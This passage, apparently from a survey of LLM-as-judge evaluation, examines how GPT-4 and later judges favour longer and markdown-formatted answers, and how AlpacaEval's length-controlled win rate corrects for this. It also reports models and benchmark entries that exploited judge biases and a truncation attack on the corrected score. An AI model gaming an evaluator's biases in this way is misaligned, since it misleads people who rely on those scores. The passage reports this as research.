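| Alpaca | 65 | 45.0 | 21.9 |
| Dolly | 91 | 45.6 | 13.7 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 162 | 46.9 | 63.1 |
| Open Assistant | 213 | 43.3 | 58.1 |
| ShareGPT | 358 | 49.3 | 70.5 |

Flan V2, a collection of older language-processing tasks with short answers, gave the best MMLU score and the worst win rate of the twelve datasets. Open Assistant barely changed the MMLU score but raised the win rate to 58.1%. Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca use the same prompts, but Alpaca's answers come from Davinci003 and GPT4-Alpaca's come from GPT-4. The GPT-4 answers are two and a half times as long, and training on them instead nearly tripled the win rate and added two points on MMLU. They are also better answers and are written in GPT-4's own style, so length doesn't explain all of the improvement.

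Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between each 13B model's win rate and the average number of unique tokens in its answers. They also built a judge that simply picks the answer with more unique tokens. Across all their models, its win rates explained 91% of the variance in GPT-4's win rates, although they were generally higher than GPT-4's.

With such a strong correlation between averages, readers learned little from AlpacaEval win rates that they couldn't have learned by measuring the length of the answers. This doesn't mean that GPT-4 was merely counting words, and Wang and colleagues didn't believe it was. A model trained on Flan V2 answers open-ended requests in a few words, and people would also mark it down for that. ShareGPT, which had the highest win rate, also had the best average score of any single dataset across all the tests.

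The team's human evaluation was more careful than most. Eighteen researchers and students compared answers to 332 instructions and were encouraged to look things up. They chose the better answer and also marked each one as acceptable if it did what the prompt asked without significant errors or repetition. Two raters agreed on whether an answer was acceptable 84% of the time. Their agreement on which answer was better was 72%, with half credit given when only one of them called a tie.

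These raters broadly confirmed the GPT-4 results. They preferred 65B Tülu to 7B Tülu, and ChatGPT to 65B Tülu. The exception was a 65B model trained only on data written by people. GPT-4 gave it a lower win rate against Davinci003 than 7B Tülu (43.4% vs. 48.6%), but the raters found its answers acceptable more often. It also scored higher than 7B Tülu on MMLU (60.4% vs. 44.8%) and solved more of a sample of school mathematics problems (60% vs. 25%). Wang and colleagues didn't ask people to compare these two models directly, so people might also have preferred the smaller model's answers while finding more of them unacceptable.

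The MT-Bench paper reports a similar result. It compares a 7B Vicuna model trained on 3,000 selected conversations with another trained on a set 77 times as large. GPT-4 gave them nearly the same MT-Bench score, 5.95 and 6.00 out of ten, but their MMLU scores were 37.3% and 47.1%. The paper concludes that a little good conversation data can teach a model the style GPT-4 prefers without adding much knowledge.

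### Human raters and style

Checking GPT-4's judgments against people's assumes that people judge well. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption by fine-tuning models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT, using up to 150 million tokens of its output. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, with three ratings for each. They rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

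On tests with fixed answers, the same kind of training did nothing or made the models worse. Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, has short answers that a program can check. LLaMA 13B scored 20% before the training and 15% after, while ChatGPT scored 31%. More imitation data did not help.

The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used a list 13% of the time, the model with the most imitation data did so 81% of the time, and a second sample from ChatGPT did so 83% of the time. The correlation between the lengths of the model's answers and ChatGPT's rose from −0.11 to 0.62. Gudibande and colleagues printed an answer to a question about reinforcement learning algorithms that they judged completely inaccurate, although it had an overview, a neat list of differences and a summary, like ChatGPT's answer.

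Gudibande and colleagues explained that crowdworkers without expertise or much time can miss errors in a confident, well-organized answer. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowdworkers', with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT. The researchers noted that GPT-4 might therefore be a cheap substitute for human raters on some tasks, and that it might share human biases. Agreement between GPT-4 and human raters can't tell us which of these explains the result.

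Wang and colleagues also found a large gap between open models and ChatGPT. But some of their datasets improved particular skills, so they thought imitation could add more than style if the data were varied enough.

### The near-zero length correlation of 2026

Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in recent judges. Across pairs of MT-Bench answers, they correlated the judge's verdict with the length of answer A minus the length of answer B. None of the 21 judges had a correlation above 0.011. The paper recommends that people validating judges no longer make verbosity bias a main focus, at least with standard prompts for comparing two answers.

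The result provides little evidence about judges from 2023, because the oldest ones in the study date from spring 2024. The researchers also used only one prompt template. To keep the comparison fair, they switched off or limited reasoning where they could in models that normally reason before answering. They warn that other prompts or settings could give different results.

A more serious problem is that the study gives no human baseline. We should expect a good judge to show some correlation with length on MT-Bench, whose models range from LLaMA 13B to GPT-4, if the better models tend to write fuller answers. The crowdworkers in AlpacaFarm chose the longer answer 62% of the time. If people's votes on MT-Bench also favor longer answers, judges that match those votes about 83% of the time should show at least a modest correlation with length. A correlation of almost exactly zero is surprising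 enough to raise doubts about the measurement.

Pooling the two answer orders could have hidden a preference for length. Suppose answer X is 300 words longer than answer Y, and a judge picks X whichever comes first. When X is in position A, the length difference (A minus B) is +300 and the verdict is A. When the answers swap places, the verdict becomes B. If the researchers recalculated the length difference as −300 after the swap, both orders correctly show a preference for length. If they kept the original +300, the two orders cancel, and even a judge that always picks the longer answer shows zero correlation between length difference and verdict.

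Norman and colleagues don't specify which calculation they used, but such small values point towards cancellation. With 2,391 pairs in two orders, two unrelated quantities would typically have a correlation of about 0.014, positive or negative, and all 21 judges' correlations are closer to zero than that. This isn't proof, since the judges saw the same answers and their chance errors would be related. But the result also fits poorly with *Judging the Judges*, in which three of five recent models still tended to prefer padded answers. Until someone repeats the calculation with human votes alongside it, the near-zero correlation is weak evidence that length bias has gone away.

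### How a judge can agree with people and still reward length

An agreement rate counts disagreements regardless of their direction. Two people who disagree about 20% of pairs often do so for unrelated reasons, and their differences largely cancel over hundreds of prompts. If a judge's disagreements with people mostly favour the longer answer, they add up and shift the win rate toward the model that writes longer answers.

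Suppose an RLHF model and its SFT model answer the same 100 prompts. On 60 of them, one answer is clearly better. Each model wins 30 of these, and GPT-4 agrees with people on all 60. The other 40 are close. People split them evenly between the models, for reasons unrelated to length, while GPT-4 always picks the longer answer.

If each model writes the longer answer in half of the 40 close pairs, GPT-4 splits those pairs evenly between the models and agrees with people on about 20 of them by chance. Overall agreement is 80%, and the win rate is 50% in both the GPT-4 and human ratings. Now suppose that RLHF makes every answer longer but no better. GPT-4 picks the RLHF model in all 40 close pairs, which raises that model's win rate to 70%, but it stays at 50% in the human ratings. GPT-4 still agrees with people on 20 of the close pairs, so overall agreement stays at 80%.

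In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues had people and GPT-4 compare DPO's summaries of online posts with those of a PPO model. People preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. With a simple prompt, GPT-4 preferred them only 47% of the time, which would make PPO the better method. The researchers noticed that GPT-4 was choosing longer, more repetitive summaries than people did, so they wrote a second prompt that also asked which summary was more concise. With that prompt, DPO's win rate rose to 54%.

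On individual pairs, GPT-4 agreed with people 70% of the time when given the simple prompt and 67% when given the concise prompt, while people agreed with each other 65% of the time. GPT-4 was therefore a better judge with the simple prompt by the usual standard of agreement with people, but it picked the wrong winner overall.

The chatbot studies in this section would not have revealed such an error, because none compared an open RLHF model with its own SFT model. AlpacaFarm did, and the ten-point gain its panel found disappeared when crowdworkers judged the answers.

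## Tests that change an answer's length but not its content

Longer answers are often better, so detecting a judge's length bias requires a controlled test, not just a correlation between length and verdicts. The experimenter lengthens an answer without adding information, then asks the judge to choose between the two versions. An unbiased judge should call a tie, or prefer the shorter version because it takes less time to read.

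Pairs of answers that people rate as ties allow a rougher check for length bias. *AudioJudge* (2025) used such pairs to test models that judge spoken answers, and every judge tended to pick the longer answer when it was at least five tokens longer. GPT-4o Audio's results still correlated above 0.9 with people's, since ties made up only about a fifth of the data and the bias didn't favor any particular model. RLHF makes the bias favor one model, because it lengthens most of that model's answers.

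### The repeated-list test

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* describes a test built from 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. GPT-4 rephrased each list without adding anything new, and the rephrased list went in front of the original. A five-item list therefore became a ten-item list that made every point twice. A judge failed if it preferred the longer version.

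Claude and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%). All the judges rated two identical answers as a tie, so the failures weren't random guesses.

GPT-4's result shows that it could spot repetition, which is a narrower skill than ignoring length. A list that makes every point twice has an obvious fault, but RLHF models usually lengthen answers with additions that seem to belong, such as an introduction, a sentence or two explaining each item, or a closing caveat. The test also had only 23 answers, so GPT-4's true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%.

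### Long answers with mistakes

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, used answers closer to ordinary ones. They took 40 of Vicuna's 80 questions, leaving out those that needed expertise or creative writing, and had GPT-4 write twelve kinds of answer to each. Half the answers were about 100 words long and half about 50. Some were correct, and others contained factual or language errors that Wu and Aji had requested and checked by hand. A typical minor error was an invented name or a wrong number. Major errors included bad advice, such as an answer about stress that recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

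Comparing every pair in both orders took 5,280 comparisons. GPT-4, Claude and 377 crowdworkers judged them, and 20 people with master's degrees judged a sample of 200. These are the Elo ratings for five of the twelve kinds of answer:

| Answer | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
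| One minor factual error, 100 words | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |

GPT-4 rated the long answers with several minor errors 110 points above the short correct ones, a gap that predicts the long answer will win about 65% of the time. The experts rated the two kinds about equally. Unlike the crowdworkers, GPT-4 rated the long answers with major errors below the short correct ones. But Wu and Aji also found cases where GPT-4 identified major errors in an answer and still preferred it to a short correct one.

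This test doesn't isolate length, because a 100-word answer can cover more than a 50-word one. The prompt also asked the judges to consider the level of detail, so it was reasonable to prefer the longer of two correct answers, although GPT-4's preference (a predicted win rate of 90%) was much stronger than the experts' (68%). Preferring an answer with about three false details to a shorter one with none is harder to defend.

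Wu and Aji then asked GPT-4 about accuracy, helpfulness and language in separate prompts. On accuracy, the short correct answers rated 1158 and the long answers with several minor errors rated 993. On helpfulness, the long answers rated higher, at 1248 to 1009. GPT-4 could evidently detect many of the errors, but apparently gave them less weight than detail when giving one overall verdict. AlpacaEval also used a single overall verdict.

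### Where GPT-4 and people disagree

Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, argued that the repeated-list test was too narrow, because it covered only questions with lists for answers and didn't compare the judges with people. They first had a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model write 100 answers to each of three writing prompts, one of them MT-Bench's request for a travel blog post about Hawaii. GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer of two answers, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. They pointed out that Vicuna's longer answers may have been better, so this result doesn't prove bias.

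They therefore turned to HH-RLHF, a public set of conversations from Anthropic with human preference labels. GPT-4 usually agreed with the label when the person had chosen the longer answer, and agreed much less often when the person had chosen the shorter one. Their measure of bias is the difference between the two rates of disagreement:

bias = P(judge disagrees, when the person chose the shorter answer) − P(judge disagrees, when the person chose the longer answer)

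GPT-4's bias was 0.328, only moderately better than GPT-3.5's 0.428. The difference between the two models was much larger in the repeated-list test.

The measure can overstate the bias because human labels contain errors. Suppose the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, and people mislabel 20% of pairs regardless of length. A perfect judge would then disagree with 27% of the labels that favor the shorter answer and 14% of those that favor the longer one, so its measured bias would be 0.13. Labeling errors could therefore explain part of GPT-4's measured bias of 0.328, but probably not all.

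The problem also appeared outside chatbot evaluation. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to judge debates between models. At first the researchers couldn't tell whether a change to the debate method had helped or had just produced longer arguments. When they told the debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words, the debaters' Elo ratings rose with the word count. Longer arguments can contain better reasons, but the researchers thought GPT-4 Turbo was favoring them over shorter, more truthful ones.

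### When a longer answer deserves to win

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to explain why length helps. They treated the quality of an answer, as a particular judge rates it, as the sum of two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that the judge will accept the answer. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse, not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. The researchers measured it with conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the answer a reader couldn't have predicted from the question. Repeating a paragraph makes an answer longer without adding information.

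In one test, GPT-4 Turbo answered AlpacaEval's questions under different instructions, then compared these answers with its ordinary ones. A win rate of 50% therefore means the instruction made no difference. Answers that repeated the same text three times won less than half the time, as did answers full of broad, unrelated details. Answers that covered all the relevant aspects of a question won 65.8% of the time, and answers limited to the crucial points won 16.0%.

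On this account, a longer answer should win when the extra words add information without making the answer less correct or consistent. People's choices fit this fairly well. Human raters preferred the detailed answers to the ordinary ones 61.6% of the time, and the concise answers to the ordinary ones 10.8% of the time. The gap between the two rates was about 50 percentage points for both people and GPT-4 Turbo, so the judge did not favor detail more than people did.

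But the account has no term for how much information the user wanted. In one of the researchers' examples, the question is whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 Turbo chose an answer with hundreds of words of discussion, while the human rater chose a much shorter one. The long answer may well have contained more information, but the question needed little more than a yes or no. The formula can describe why GPT-4 Turbo preferred the long answer, but it can't be used to judge whether that preference was right.

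Hu and colleagues also built a version of AlpacaEval called AdapAlpaca, which compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length. GPT-4 Turbo wrote five sets of references, from under 200 words to between 800 and 1,000. The researchers used them to measure how much DPO improved the Tülu 2 models. With ordinary references, DPO raised the win rate by 4.7 points for the 7B model, 6.5 for the 13B and 8.3 for the 70B. With references of similar length, the gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points. DPO made the answers about 40% longer, but roughly two thirds to five sixths of the gain remained when the references were of similar length.

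This is encouraging for DPO, but the lengths are only loosely matched, since two answers in the same range can differ by almost 200 words. A reference that GPT-4 Turbo wrote to a word limit may also be worse than one it wrote without a limit.

### Recent judges

The clearest test of newer judges is in *Judging the Judges*, by Sadman Kabir Soumik. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions on mathematics, coding, creative writing, facts and following instructions, then wrote a version of each answer with more elaboration but no new facts. The originals averaged 64 words and the expanded versions 178. In 16 pairs the "expanded" version was shorter, so Soumik scored each verdict by which answer was actually longer.

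The bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share on which it chose the shorter one. A judge that always called a tie would score 0, and one that always picked the longer answer would score +1. The table also gives scores for judges prompted to reason step by step and scores from a separate test of formatting.

| Judge | Longer answer, plain prompt | Longer answer, step-by-step prompt | Markdown formatting, plain prompt |
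|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.68 |

With only 50 pairs, each length score has a standard error of up to 0.14. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favored the longer answers, but Claude's apparent preference for short ones could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o was close to neutral with the plain prompt and favored longer answers with the step-by-step prompt, so a single score doesn't describe a judge well. Soumik ran the tests between April and June 2025, and stronger models have since replaced all five.

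In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) made a harder test by setting length against quality. They had a model shorten the better answer and lengthen the worse one in 500 human-labelled pairs, then kept the 291 pairs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro still chose the better answer. Among the pairs each judge had originally judged correctly, they counted how often it got the rewritten version wrong. GPT-3.5 reversed 66.0% of its correct verdicts, OpenAI's o4-mini 30.5%, DeepSeek-R1 22.5%, Kimi K2 13.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 11.2%. On the original pairs, o4-mini and Claude had similar accuracy (89.0% and 88.7%), so a judge's accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor guide to how easily length can mislead it.

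Some of these reversals may be reasonable, since shortening a good answer can remove part of what made it good. But the filter probably hid some length bias, because Gemini 2.5 Pro itself favors longer answers, according to Soumik's test, and would have thrown out some of the pairs in which length was most persuasive.

Stronger judges generally show less verbosity bias. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) padded answers with a fixed piece of harmless filler and measured a verbosity bias of 0.547 for Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model, and about 0.13 for several recent MiniMax models. But the scores also depend on the test. In *BabelJudge* (2026), Qwen2.5 7B had a verbosity score of 0.075 in English and 0.250 in Hindi, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that length reversed 36.2% of the same model's correct verdicts.

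### Why one 2026 study found almost no effect

Norman and colleagues tested all five of Soumik's judges and found almost no correlation between length and verdicts, so the choice of models can't explain the difference from Soumik's results. Their prompt could explain some of it, given how much GPT-4o's score changed with the wording. The prompt is a less likely explanation for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored at least +0.32 with every prompt that Soumik reported for this test.

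The tests also used different kinds of answers. Soumik's pairs differ in little besides length, while MT-Bench pairs come from different models and often differ greatly in quality. A judge that uses length only to settle close cases would often favor the longer answer in Soumik's test, but much less often on MT-Bench. Long, rambling answers from weak models would reduce the correlation further, because judges give them lower scores.

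These differences could explain a small correlation on MT-Bench, but they seem unlikely to bring it to almost exactly zero for 21 judges. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) found a strong correlation between answer length and win rate in the original MT-Bench verdicts, both for GPT-4 and for the human raters. Correlations with win rates are usually stronger than correlations across individual pairs, and GPT-4 is an older judge. Still, the result for human raters makes it more likely that the 2026 calculation let the two answer orders cancel out.

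### Formatting

Formatting mattered far more than length for three of Soumik's five judges, and at least about as much for a fourth. He compared answers in plain prose with the same content in markdown, the notation chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold type, and showed the judges each pair in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 had scores of about +0.7 in favor of markdown.

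Markdown might be easier to read, so Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while the four judges with a strong preference chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The two people agreed on only about half the pairs, so they are a weak standard for comparison, but their disagreement suggests that people find the choice close. The judges' preference was strongest for mathematics, factual questions and coding, where headings and lists are probably most useful, and weakest for creative writing.

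Zhou and colleagues tested formatting as they had tested length, this time by improving the worse answer's formatting. This reversed 41.1% of GPT-3.5's correct verdicts, 22.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 13.7% of o4-mini's. Claude was about twice as sensitive to formatting as to length, and the reverse was true of o4-mini.

Neither study included the 2023 version of GPT-4, so we can't tell from them how much formatting affected the early leaderboards. But the answers in AlpacaFarm were longer and had more lists after RLHF, so correcting for length alone may not remove all of the advantage from formatting.

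## Correcting win rates for length

By early 2024, AlpacaEval had GPT-4 Turbo's judgments of more than 120 models, all answering the same 805 prompts, along with the length of every answer. Its developers used these records to estimate how much of each model's win rate came from length, and removed that part. Unlike the controlled tests in the previous section, this method doesn't need specially edited pairs of answers, which a public leaderboard lacks. OpenAI had made a similar adjustment to human ratings of summaries in 2020.

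### The regression

Dubois and colleagues asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Nobody can observe this directly, so they estimated it with a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting outcomes that have two possible values. For each prompt, the regression predicts the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer to the baseline's:

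P(model preferred) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

Here logistic(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), which turns any number into a probability. A total of zero gives 50%, and a positive total favors the model. The three terms are:

- Model term: θ_m − θ_b, the general advantage of model m over baseline b.
- Length term: φ · tanh(Δ / sd(Δ)), where Δ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and sd(Δ) is the standard deviation of that difference.
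- Instruction term: (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x, where γ_x is the difficulty of prompt x for the baseline, and the ψ values set how much that difficulty matters for each model.

Dubois and colleagues included the instruction term because models do better on some kinds of prompt than others, and accounting for this makes the other estimates more precise. The term doesn't represent a bias that needs removing.

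Dividing by the standard deviation expresses the length difference in units of its usual variation. The tanh then flattens large differences, since tanh(1) is 0.76, tanh(2) is 0.96 and no input gives more than 1. The assumption is that a judge who is impressed by 300 extra words won't be twice as impressed by 600. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model.

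To get the length-controlled win rate, the developers set the length term to zero, recalculate the probability for each prompt, and average over prompts.

Suppose a model has a model term of −0.4 and a length coefficient of 1.2, and its answer to a prompt is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Ignoring the instruction term, the length term is 1.2 × tanh(1) ≈ 0.91, the total is 0.51, and the judge prefers the model about 63% of the time. With the length term set to zero, the total is −0.4 and the probability is about 40%, so the regression estimates that the model would usually lose at equal length. If its answer were two standard deviations longer, the model would win about 68% of the time, and more length could not raise this above 69%.

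Dubois and colleagues first fitted all the models together to estimate each prompt's difficulty. They then kept those difficulties fixed and fitted each model's own coefficients separately, so that adding a model to the leaderboard wouldn't change the others' scores. As with an ordinary win rate, the corrected score of the baseline against itself is 50%, and if a model scores 40% against the baseline, the baseline scores 60% against the model.

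### Changes to the leaderboard

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues asked several models to answer either as concisely as possible or in as much detail as possible. A good correction should make the score less sensitive to these instructions. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers for four of the models.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: corrected | Ordinary: raw | Ordinary: corrected | Detailed: raw | Detailed: corrected |
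|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

A single sentence in the prompt could change GPT-4 Turbo's raw score by 41 points, but its corrected score by only about 10. Mixtral's corrected score barely changed. Claude 2.1's corrected score still rose five points when it wrote in more detail, matching the score of ordinary answers from the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (0613). Concise answers still scored somewhat lower after correction, perhaps because some of them left out useful information.

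The correction also reordered the leaderboard. These are some of the changes as of March 2024:

| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate (%) | Corrected win rate (%) | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0 | 40.4 | +5 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 1,549 | 26.5 | 36.6 | +5 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4 | 32.7 | +10 |
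| GPT-4 (0613) | 1,140 | 15.8 | 30.2 | +20 |
| Snorkel's Mistral, DPO, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 | −8 |
| Contextual AI's Mistral, KTO | 2,521 | 33.2 | 29.7 | −8 |
| Guanaco 13B | 1,774 | 3.5 | 3.0 | −12 |

Snorkel's entry was a small Mistral model trained with DPO, and a ranking model picked the best of its 16 answers to each prompt. Its raw win rate was higher than Claude 3 Opus's and more than twice that of GPT-4 (0613). After the length correction, its win rate was roughly level with GPT-4 (0613)'s, which is still surprisingly high for a model of its size.

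Dubois and colleagues found that proprietary models generally gained and that the biggest losses were among open models trained with RLHF. They considered this consistent with open models having exploited AlpacaEval's length bias. The pattern has exceptions. Qwen1.5 72B is an open model, but its answers were shorter than the baseline's and it rose five places. Guanaco 13B fell the most places of any model in the table despite having no RLHF, though its score dropped by only half a point, and small changes can reorder models near the bottom.

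Snorkel started from Mistral's 7-billion-parameter chat model, which scored 14.7% raw and 17.1% corrected, according to Klu's copy of the leaderboard. The correction cut Snorkel's lead over that model from 20.2 points to 12.9. By this estimate, length accounts for about a third of the improvement, and DPO and the 16 attempts at each answer account for the rest.

### Agreement with public votes

Dubois and colleagues also compared the leaderboard with Chatbot Arena's. Across 38 models, the correction raised the Spearman correlation between the two rankings from 0.94 to 0.98. A bootstrap test, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data, gave a p-value of 0.07. This is decent evidence that the correction helped, though it falls short of the conventional 0.05 threshold. Models ranging from Alpaca to GPT-4 are also fairly easy to rank correctly.

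Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, made a harder comparison using only 20 of the strongest models. The corrected AlpacaEval ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the Arena's, and 0.88 with one based on votes on difficult English prompts, after they adjusted those votes for length and formatting. They didn't report correlations for the raw win rate, so we can't tell from their study how much of the agreement came from the correction.

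Chatbot Arena is also an imperfect standard, because its voters may favor longer answers too. If they do, removing all of the judge's length bias could make its rankings agree less with the Arena's. The rise in correlation to 0.98 suggests that GPT-4 Turbo rewarded length more than the voters did, but it doesn't show that the voters were indifferent to length or that length deserves no credit.

### Attacks on the corrected score

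The correction created a new way to game the metric, which Dubois and colleagues tested. They cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, keeping only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, as it should be for a model that hardly answers anything. But because nearly all the losses came with very short answers, the regression attributed them to length and predicted that the model would do well at normal length, giving a corrected win rate of 25.9%.

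A weak penalty on large values of φ limits this. With the penalty, the regression attributes poor results to the model term first and uses length only for what remains. This cut the cheating model's score to 12.2%, still more than three times its raw score, and had almost no effect on honest models.

Dubois and colleagues tested two simpler corrections that others had suggested. The length-balanced win rate is the average of two win rates, one on prompts where the model's answer was longer than the baseline's and one on prompts where it was shorter. The length-normalized win rate is the raw win rate divided by a function of the average length difference. In the table, "sensitivity" is how much the score varies between concise, ordinary and detailed answers.

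| Method | Sensitivity to length instructions | Gain from cutting answers (points) | Correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 26% | 0.0 | 0.94 |
| Length-controlled | 10% | 8.5 | 0.98 |
| Length-normalized | 15% | 3.6 | 0.96 |
| Length-balanced | 15% | 40.8 | 0.95 |

The length-balanced method did badly against the attack because a handful of good, full-length answers can make up one group and so determine half the score. The length-normalized method is simpler than the regression and resisted the attack better, but Dubois and colleagues preferred the regression because it did better on the other two measures and its output can be read as a win rate.

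A correction for length doesn't remove a judge's other biases. By December 2024, several entries built on 9-billion-parameter models had corrected win rates of 75% to 79% against GPT-4 Turbo, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o had scored 57.5% that July. One of the small models had a raw win rate of 77.8% and a corrected one of 76.7%, so length can't explain its lead. It is more likely that its training matched the judge's other preferences than that it was a better chatbot than GPT-4o. The top entry was made to show that people could game the benchmark.

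### Confusing quality with length

The regression estimates φ from differences among a model's own answers. If the judge favors the model more often on prompts where its answer is unusually long compared with the baseline's, the regression attributes this to length. But a model may write more on subjects it handles better, and the correction would then remove some wins that reflect better content. The corrected win rates would be too low for long-winded models and too high for terse ones.

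Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) proved a stronger version of this point in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* They considered a regression in which each answer has its own quality and the judge also has a preference for elaborate answers. If the judge usually picks a long answer over a short one, the long answer may be better, the two may be equally good and the judge may like elaboration, or both may be partly true. These explanations predict exactly the same verdicts, so more data doesn't help. When Xu and colleagues increased the number of comparisons 26-fold, the verdicts still contained no information about which explanation was right.

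AlpacaEval's regression produces an estimate by assuming that, after adjusting for difficulty, a model's quality is the same on every prompt. It therefore counts any remaining connection between length and winning as length bias. The estimate depends heavily on this assumption, and the verdicts alone can't show whether it is true.

Xu and colleagues found that this kind of correction helps in some settings and does harm in others. One subset of the LLMBar test contains pairs in which the worse answer looks superficially better. On that subset, correcting GPT-4o mini's verdicts for length and formatting raised its agreement with human labels from 58% to 86%, though the researchers used human labels to fit the correction. On SummEval, a set of summaries where people tended to rate longer ones higher, the judge identified 52% of the best summaries before a correction that used no labels and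 43% after it.

They suggest two ways around the problem. An evaluator can collect a few dozen trusted labels and apply the correction only if it improves agreement with them. Or the evaluator can show the judge the same content at two lengths, as in the controlled tests described earlier, so that any difference in the verdicts must come from presentation.

Their results also suggest that length correction matters less with stronger judges. In a test where elaboration was unrelated to quality, the correction substantially improved five cheap judges. Seven others, most of them recent frontier models, identified the best answers perfectly without it, although the researchers tested several of these on only one to three sets of answers. In contrast, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports a verbosity bias in all five of the 2026 language models tested as judges.

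### When the extra length is the improvement

Hu and colleagues also calculated the corrected win rate for the concise and detailed answers from the previous section, and for a third set that GPT-4 Turbo wrote when told to be detailed, relevant and logical. Each win rate is again against GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers.

| Instruction to GPT-4 Turbo | Human raters (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Corrected win rate (%) |
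|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 |
| Be detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 |

The raw win rate was within about five points of the human figure each time, while the corrected rate was off by 7 to 24 points. People preferred the detailed, relevant and logical answers two thirds of the time, but their corrected score was no higher than that of the ordinary answers. Hu and colleagues concluded that adjusting for length after the comparison is unreliable, because length affects what people prefer.

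Dubois and colleagues would probably count the 49.4% as a success, because the same model wrote both sets of answers and they wanted a score that measures the model and doesn't change much with the prompt. The disagreement is about what the score is for. A company deciding which answers to show its users should care that people preferred the fuller ones. Someone asking whether training made a model more capable should want a score that one sentence in the prompt can't raise.

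RLHF falls between these cases. Part of its effect may be like adding "be detailed" to every prompt, so that the model gives by default the fuller answers it could already have written if asked. Users may like this, and the raw win rate counts it as a gain. The corrected win rate mostly excludes it, along with any gain from padding.

Comparing responses at equal length is a simplification, as Dubois and colleagues acknowledged. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), researchers at Meta and New York University argued that many prompts have no single right length. A question about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on where the user will read the answer.

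One variant of AlpacaEval adds a word limit to 802 of its prompts. Each limit is the length of the shortest of three answers, from GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large, and that answer is also the baseline. A model that exceeds the limit automatically loses. GPT-4 Turbo's April 2024 version exceeded it on 49% of prompts and won only 29% of its comparisons. Llama 3 70B exceeded it on 10% and won 38.5%, the highest of the standard models. Because the prompt states the desired length, evaluators don't need to estimate a length effect afterwards. But the win rate partly measures how well a model obeys word limits, which most users never set.

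### Length adjustment in later benchmarks

Many benchmark builders adjusted for length in some way. Li and colleagues gave Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, an optional adjustment for length, headings, bold text and lists. Telling Llama 3.1 70B to give more detail raised its raw score from 44.5 to 53.5 but lowered its adjusted score from 41.7 to 39.8. Telling it to use more markdown formatting left its raw score almost unchanged but lowered its adjusted score to 34.9, so the adjustment may have gone too far in that case.

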